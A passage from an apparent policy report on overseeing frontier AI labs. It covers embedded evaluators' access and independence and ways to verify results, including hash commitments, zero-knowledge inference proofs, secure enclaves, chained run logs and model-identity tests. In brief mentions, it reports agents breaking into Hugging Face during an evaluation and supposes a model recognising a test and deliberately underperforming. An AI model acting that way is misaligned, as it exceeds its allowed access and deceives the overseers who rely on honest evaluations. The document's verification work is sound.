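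Even if OpenAI's account is right, the case may discourage other employees from speaking. An employee who is not on the approved list but wants to report a concern to Apollo now knows that Apollo will have to tell the company. They may also wonder whether they will be fired for what they say. A written rule about what staff can tell evaluators, with protection for anyone who follows it, would reduce that fear. The day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR proposed private staff interviews, prompt publication and openness about limits on access.

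### Watching development instead of testing the finished model

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) gives the case for having evaluators inside a company. Unlike an outside tester who receives a finished model a week before launch, they can watch models develop during training, follow the decisions behind a release and ask employees questions.

Timing is probably the best argument for continuous access. METR's review of the models Anthropic had on 15 July appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks later. If progress was twice as fast as before, those weeks contained about as much progress as 32 weeks used to. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training two more models between August and October. Readers who wanted to know the company's current risk therefore got a careful assessment of its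 risk in July.

A model can also cause trouble before its release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so a test scheduled for launch day would have come too late. Companies may use a strong model for months to build its successor, and some never release it. METR found it useful to know when each Anthropic model became available to most employees, because this showed what the company could use at the time.

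Inside access could also help auditors deal with evaluation awareness, because records of a model doing ordinary work for a company's engineers show how it behaves when it has less reason to suspect a test.

But continuous access takes a lot of time. METR's 11-week study took about 27 person-weeks and examined one question at one company. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects METR's team to spend most of its effort keeping up with internal documents and to leave something important unread. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though it accepts that the comparison is imperfect. Krell replies that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff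 and decades of established procedure. Bank examiners also work for the state, so a bank cannot dismiss them.

Tests of finished models still have advantages, because another team can repeat them and the evaluator has to trust fewer internal records. Brundage and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of checking. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as management and safety culture at regular intervals, with extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident. Automated systems would monitor for faster changes between reviews.

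They also want each conclusion to come with conditions under which it stops being valid. For example, METR's agreement that the July models posed low risk might expire once Anthropic gave its staff a model that scored higher by a set amount. Readers would then know the conclusion was out of date, even if the new assessment was not ready.

### Dependence on the host

Evaluators who spend months in a company's office rely on the company for nearly everything they need, including computers and documents. The company can make their work easier or harder through many small decisions that never appear in a report.

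Anthropic's tiers also give evaluators a motive to be agreeable at first. SecureBio needs approval to publish, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after its current review. There are sound reasons to start cautiously with a new partner, but an evaluator that starts out agreeable may find it hard to change its tone later.

To protect trade secrets, the companies have discussed preventing evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This could increase evaluators' dependence on the companies that host them. If the rule applied only to individuals, a large evaluator could assign different people to each company. If it applied to whole organisations, METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and would have inside access only to the one it chose. It would also lose the chance to notice that one company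 had solved a problem the other considered unsolvable.

So far, METR's published work gives little sign of capture. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR criticised a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. After this review, Anthropic gave METR more access, and METR then reported that kind of acceleration.

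This evidence is encouraging, but it covers only one evaluator and one company. After a critical report, a company could drop a small newcomer more easily than it could drop METR. The public also sees only finished, published reviews, not the questions an evaluator decided not to ask or the criticisms it softened before sending the draft.

Fixed terms of access could reduce the pressure on evaluators. An evaluator with guaranteed access for two years can publish a harsh report in the third month without worrying about losing access. Rotating some of the evaluator's staff would bring in people who had not yet made friends at the company, but each would need time to learn the company's systems, and a team of six cannot spare many people for that.

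## Ways to check a result without trusting the people who report it

Embedded evaluators can see things that outsiders can't, but readers still have to trust most of what they report. Cryptography, complete records and repeat tests can replace some of that trust with evidence that outsiders can check.

Suppose an evaluator reports that a company's new model answered 12% of 500 questions about making chemical weapons, below the 20% limit that the company had set for release. An outsider who relies on this result has to believe five things:

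1. The evaluator fixed the questions, the limit and the analysis before seeing any results.
2. The answers came from the named model.
3. The evaluator reported every run.
4. The grading was correct.
5. The company released the same model that the evaluator tested.

### Fixing the test in advance

A cryptographic commitment lets the evaluator show later what it had planned, without revealing the plan too early. It uses a hash function, a public program that turns any file into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash under SHA-256, a common hash function. The evaluator would take four steps:

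1. Put the questions, answer key, 20% limit and analysis plan in a file, and add a long random number.
2. Compute the file's hash and publish it through an independent service that records the date.
3. Run the test.
4. Publish the file along with the results.

Anyone can then hash the published file and compare the result with the earlier hash. If the model scored 22% and the evaluator then quietly raised the limit to 25%, the two hashes would not match.

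The random number keeps the plan secret until then. Without it, someone who knew everything except the limit could hash 100 versions of the file, one for each whole percentage, and see which matched. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) calls this protection "hiding" and uses "binding" to mean that nobody can, in practice, open one commitment to two different files. An evaluator who wants to reuse the questions can hash them separately and show them only to a reviewer.

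Some researchers already commit publicly to their evaluation plans. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) lists the SHA-256 hashes of five plans and explains how to recompute them. Putting a plan on record also exposes departures from it. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026) discloses two. The plan was to evaluate nothing until all sixty training runs had finished, but the software evaluated each run as it ended. The researchers then corrected a denominator in the plan from 1,224 to 2,448 after seeing results, and readers can compare the correction with the original.

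A commitment to a test's rules doesn't prove that the evaluator hadn't already run the test. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out that AI experiments are so easy to rerun that researchers may be tempted to see the results before they register their plans. Its template requires them to confirm that they haven't started collecting data, but the paper acknowledges that this doesn't guarantee compliance. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), one run began 18 seconds after the rules went on record, and its log identifies the version of the rules it used. This links the run to the rules, but an earlier, unrecorded run is still possible.

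An evaluator could also commit to ten plans and reveal only the one that gave the best result. A public register of every evaluator's commitments would expose this. Evaluators who committed to testing a company's next model would also find it harder to run the tests in advance, unless they had access before the release.

### Proving which model gave the answers

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone check that a statement is true without learning the secret behind it. An AI company can use one to show that certain weights produced a given answer from a given prompt, without revealing the weights. The company first publishes a commitment to the weights and later attaches a proof to each answer.

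The proof has to be much easier to check than the original computation. Running a language model consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. Suppose a company claims that multiplying grid A by grid B gives grid C, and each has 5,000 rows and columns. Redoing this in the ordinary way takes 125 billion multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random column of numbers r, multiply B by r and then A by the result, and compare the answer with C times r. This takes only 75 million multiplications. If C contains even one error, the two answers will almost certainly differ. (With whole-number arithmetic that wraps around at a prime near 2 billion, the chance of missing an error is at most about one in 2 billion.)

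Proof systems apply related random checks to the whole computation. The software derives the random numbers from a hash of what the company has already committed to, so the company can't choose its values to suit the checks. The software also masks the values it reveals so that the weights stay secret.

The company must commit to the model before it sees the test questions. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* describes a procedure in which the company sees the audit data first, so it could fit the model to the test.

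### FlashProve and its competitors

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic published FlashProve, an open-source research prototype. Its team tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token (a word or part of a word). Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that one H100 graphics processor can prove about 110 tokens per second. The one-off commitment to the weights takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests.

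This is a large improvement on an earlier system, VerInf, which took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). A competing system, described in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), handles longer texts but does not hide the weights. Solberg estimates that a company with a secret model would leak its weights after about 20,000 proofs, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

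| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Time to prove compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times the GPU time | 41 to 50 times as long |
| Size of one proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check on one processor thread or core | 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
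| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The overheads are not directly comparable because Anthropic compared FlashProve with vLLM, a fast and widely used program for running models, while Solberg used his own software as the baseline.

If a company proved only one request in 1,000, FlashProve's overhead would add roughly 7 to 9% to its computing bill. Random checks could still catch a fair amount of cheating. If the company used a cheaper model for 1% of requests, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of those requests about 95% of the time. This works only if the company doesn't know which requests will be checked until it has answered them.

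A company also has to be able to prove its honest answers, which is currently a problem. FlashProve proves the output of a version of the model that uses whole numbers and always picks the most likely next token. Companies normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds slightly differently depending on the hardware and how the software groups requests, and they often choose tokens partly at random. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies produced in the ordinary way matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position.

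Solberg cites FlashProve's finding that the two versions preferred different tokens at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts. If these differences were independent, the two versions would produce the same 100-token reply less than once in 1,000 times. A company would therefore have to serve the whole-number version or accept a looser check, such as the one FlashProve offers. Ticong notes that passing this looser check doesn't establish how the text was generated.

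The default proof also covers only one token. Users can check every token in a reply, with no measurable loss of speed. Solberg points out that even then, FlashProve would accept a reply the company had cut short.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a way to check ordinary floating-point answers. Song is an independent researcher, and the project is separate from Anthropic's. The software records the computation and checks random parts of it, allowing for rounding. If half the computation is wrong, 20 random checks will all miss it only about once in a million times. The system uses 315 checks because a dishonest company could keep trying until it got lucky. But under the default settings, a company could get just under half of the computation wrong and pass every time. Lowering that tolerance to 10% takes 2,073 checks and makes proofs about 6.6 times as expensive. So far, Song has proved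 complete responses only from models much smaller than Llama 4 Maverick.

A mathematically sound proof still depends on the software that produces and checks it. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (April 2026) showed that bugs in Google's code, since fixed, had allowed a false proof in another field. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify FlashProve's protocol and a slow version of the checking software. The fast version hasn't been verified this way, though it agreed with the slow one on every test proof. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the verified protocol and the running code match exactly.

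### Running the test on secure hardware

A secure enclave is a part of a computer that encrypts its contents so that even the computer's owner can't read them. The chip holds a secret key from its manufacturer. When software loads, the chip hashes the code and signs the hash with that key, a step called attestation. A remote evaluator can check the signature, confirm that the enclave is running the agreed code, and only then send the key that decrypts the test questions.

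Google used this method in August 2026 to let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google could not see the questions and the evaluators could not see the weights. In one of the two tests, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used unpublished questions from a safety benchmark. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran the other test with its own questions.

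The model runs normally inside an enclave, so the company does not have to prove every multiplication. But outsiders have to trust the hardware instead of a mathematical proof. Song lists the manufacturer's keys, the chip's built-in software and its resistance to eavesdropping among the possible weak points. In this pilot, the enclave was part of Google's own cloud service, so Google supplied both the model and much of the security.

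Attesting to the code alone doesn't identify the model's weights, so the enclave would also have to sign a hash of them. Outsiders could then compare that hash with one from the servers the public uses. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes publishing signed results in a public registry so that users can check that they are using the audited model.

### Recording every run

Even a perfect proof of one run can mislead if the evaluator hides the others. Suppose the model can really answer 21% of such questions, which is above the 20% limit. On 500 randomly chosen questions, it still has about a 27% chance of scoring below the limit. If the evaluator runs six such tests, each with new questions, there is about an 85% chance that at least one score falls below it.

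A complete run log makes it harder to hide runs. The software creates an entry whenever a run starts, then adds the model version, settings, questions and full answers. Each entry also includes the hash of the previous one, so anyone who deletes a run has to recompute every later entry. If the evaluator publishes the latest hash every day, outsiders can see that the rewritten log no longer matches the published hashes.

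A run that the evaluator never entered won't appear in the log. When the model runs on someone else's computers, the owner's usage records provide a second count of the requests. If the log lists 500 requests and the bill covers 3,000, the evaluator would need to explain the difference. A company that tests its own model on its own computers controls both records, so outsiders gain much less from comparing them.

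Complete logs also help researchers investigate a result later, because a model's behaviour can change under the same version name. But the logs can contain secret questions and dangerous answers, so the evaluator may have to give them to a trusted reviewer instead of publishing them.

*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) proposes counting every test that an evaluator starts, including unfinished ones, against a limited allowance for error. If the total allowance were 5% and the evaluator planned five tests, each would have to meet a 1% standard. Repeated attempts would then no longer raise the overall chance of a lucky pass.

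### Checking grades and repeating the test

A reviewer who has the logs can regrade a random sample of answers. If 5% of the grades are wrong, a sample of 60 will include at least one wrong grade about 95% of the time. The evaluator should finalize the log before anyone draws the sample. Otherwise, it could correct only the entries it knows the reviewer will see. Regrading works well when there is a clear right answer. For a long chemistry answer, two experts may honestly disagree, and a third opinion may be more useful than any proof.

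An independent rerun also tests the evaluation software and the instructions. Epoch's score for o3 on FrontierMath was at least 15 percentage points below OpenAI's, though changes to the model and the test may explain the gap.

The speed of proof systems is easier to retest. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) repeated a published speed test on a model with 0.27 billion parameters and got a median of 57.1 tokens per minute over three runs, 11% below the reported rate. The runs differed by only 0.5%, so chance variation probably doesn't explain the shortfall, but different hardware might.

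Tests of AI agents are much more sensitive to such differences. In an account of joint testing by several countries' institutes, UK AISI quotes an earlier finding that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". A second team therefore needs the same software, settings and model version as the first. If its score still differs, it can change one of these at a time to find the cause.

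The second team also needs the questions, which the first may want to keep secret. Under shared custody, the evaluator encrypts the questions and splits the key between two organisations, so both have to agree before anyone can read them. This protects the questions from a single careless or dishonest custodian. But the two organisations could collude, either could block a rerun, and anyone who sees the decrypted questions could leak them.

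### Checking that the public gets the same model

If the evaluator publishes the commitment to the model it tested, customers can check later proofs against it. As Ticong points out, they need to get this commitment from the evaluator or another trusted source, because a dishonest company could supply one for a different model.

Someone who has the model's weights can use a statistical test that takes fewer resources. Activation-DiFR compresses the numbers inside a running model into a short fingerprint, which the tester compares with one from a trusted copy. According to a summary by MATS, an AI safety research programme, the test needed just two output tokens to detect a version of the model compressed to 4 bits, with an AUROC above 0.999. An AUROC that high means the test separates the two versions almost perfectly, but the false-alarm rate depends on the threshold the tester sets for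 flagging a result.

Song notes that such tests work when the tester has the weights, the full prompt and the random numbers used to choose tokens. An embedded evaluator might get all three, but an ordinary customer of a company that keeps its model secret won't.

Customers can only compare answers. Suppose the genuine model answers a particular question with "yes" 60% of the time and a cheaper one does so 50% of the time. The tester wants at most a 1% chance of accusing an honest company and a 5% chance of missing a dishonest one:

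| Share of requests sent to the cheaper model | Answers the tester needs |
|---|---|
| 100% | About 385 |
| 50% | About 1,500 |
| 10% | About 38,000 |

Detecting a difference one-tenth as large takes about 100 times as many answers, which is why the number rises so quickly. Using several questions on which the models differ more would help. But the tester still needs to know how the genuine model answers, and a company that recognises the repeated questions could send them all to that model. A harmless software change might also shift the answers and cause a false alarm.

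The same weights don't guarantee the same behaviour either. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* cites Claude Fable 5's hidden filter and argues that companies should take guarantees about how they run a model as seriously as their published rules for its behaviour. The commitment should therefore cover hidden instructions and filters as well as weights. Song's design covers hidden instructions but not separate safety filters.

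### How the methods compare

| Method | Doubts it removes | Cost | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Whether the plan changed after the evaluator published the hash | Almost nothing | Ready, and some researchers use it |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Which model gave the answer, in the test or in public use | 72 to 94 times the GPU time with FlashProve | Research prototype |
| Secure hardware | Which code ran, and which model if the enclave signs a hash of the weights | Special hardware and agreement on the code | Pilot in August 2026 |
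| Complete run log | Whether the evaluator deleted or changed a recorded run | Storage and protection of sensitive answers | Ready, but can't reveal unrecorded runs |
| Regrading a sample | Whether many grades are wrong | A few hours to several days of expert time | Ready where a reviewer can see the answers |
| Independent rerun | Whether the result depends on one team's mistakes | About as much as the first test | Ready for public models, if the questions are available |
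| Shared custody | Whether one custodian leaked or changed the questions | Coordination between organisations | Feasible, but needs willing custodians |
| Identity test with the weights | Whether the service runs a compressed or different model | A trusted copy and some computing time | Software available |
| Identity test without the weights | Whether the service often uses a different model | Hundreds to tens of thousands of requests | Weak against occasional switching |

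The costs of regrading and reruns are rough estimates, since both depend heavily on the test.

### Why a verified score can still mislead

Even if the evaluator uses every method in the table and the 12% holds up, the questions might cover only textbook chemistry, while the real danger is that the model can help someone fix a failed experiment. A commitment proves that the evaluator chose these questions in advance, and a rerun shows that another team gets a similar score. Neither shows that a person must be able to answer such questions to make a weapon.

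Cryptographic checks would also miss mistakes in the answer key. If Epoch had published hashes of the original FrontierMath answers, the hashes would have matched even though a large share of the problems had errors. A zero-knowledge proof would show that the answers came from a particular model, but not whether the model had recognised the test and deliberately answered badly.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed standard for reporting evaluations, asks evaluators to state what they are measuring and which claim about the model the result should support. Critics can then point out where the measurement falls short of the claim, but showing that it does support the claim takes a different kind of evidence. For the chemistry test, researchers could ask novices to attempt a harmless procedure that requires similar skills, with and without a model's help, and see whether models with higher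 scores help them more.
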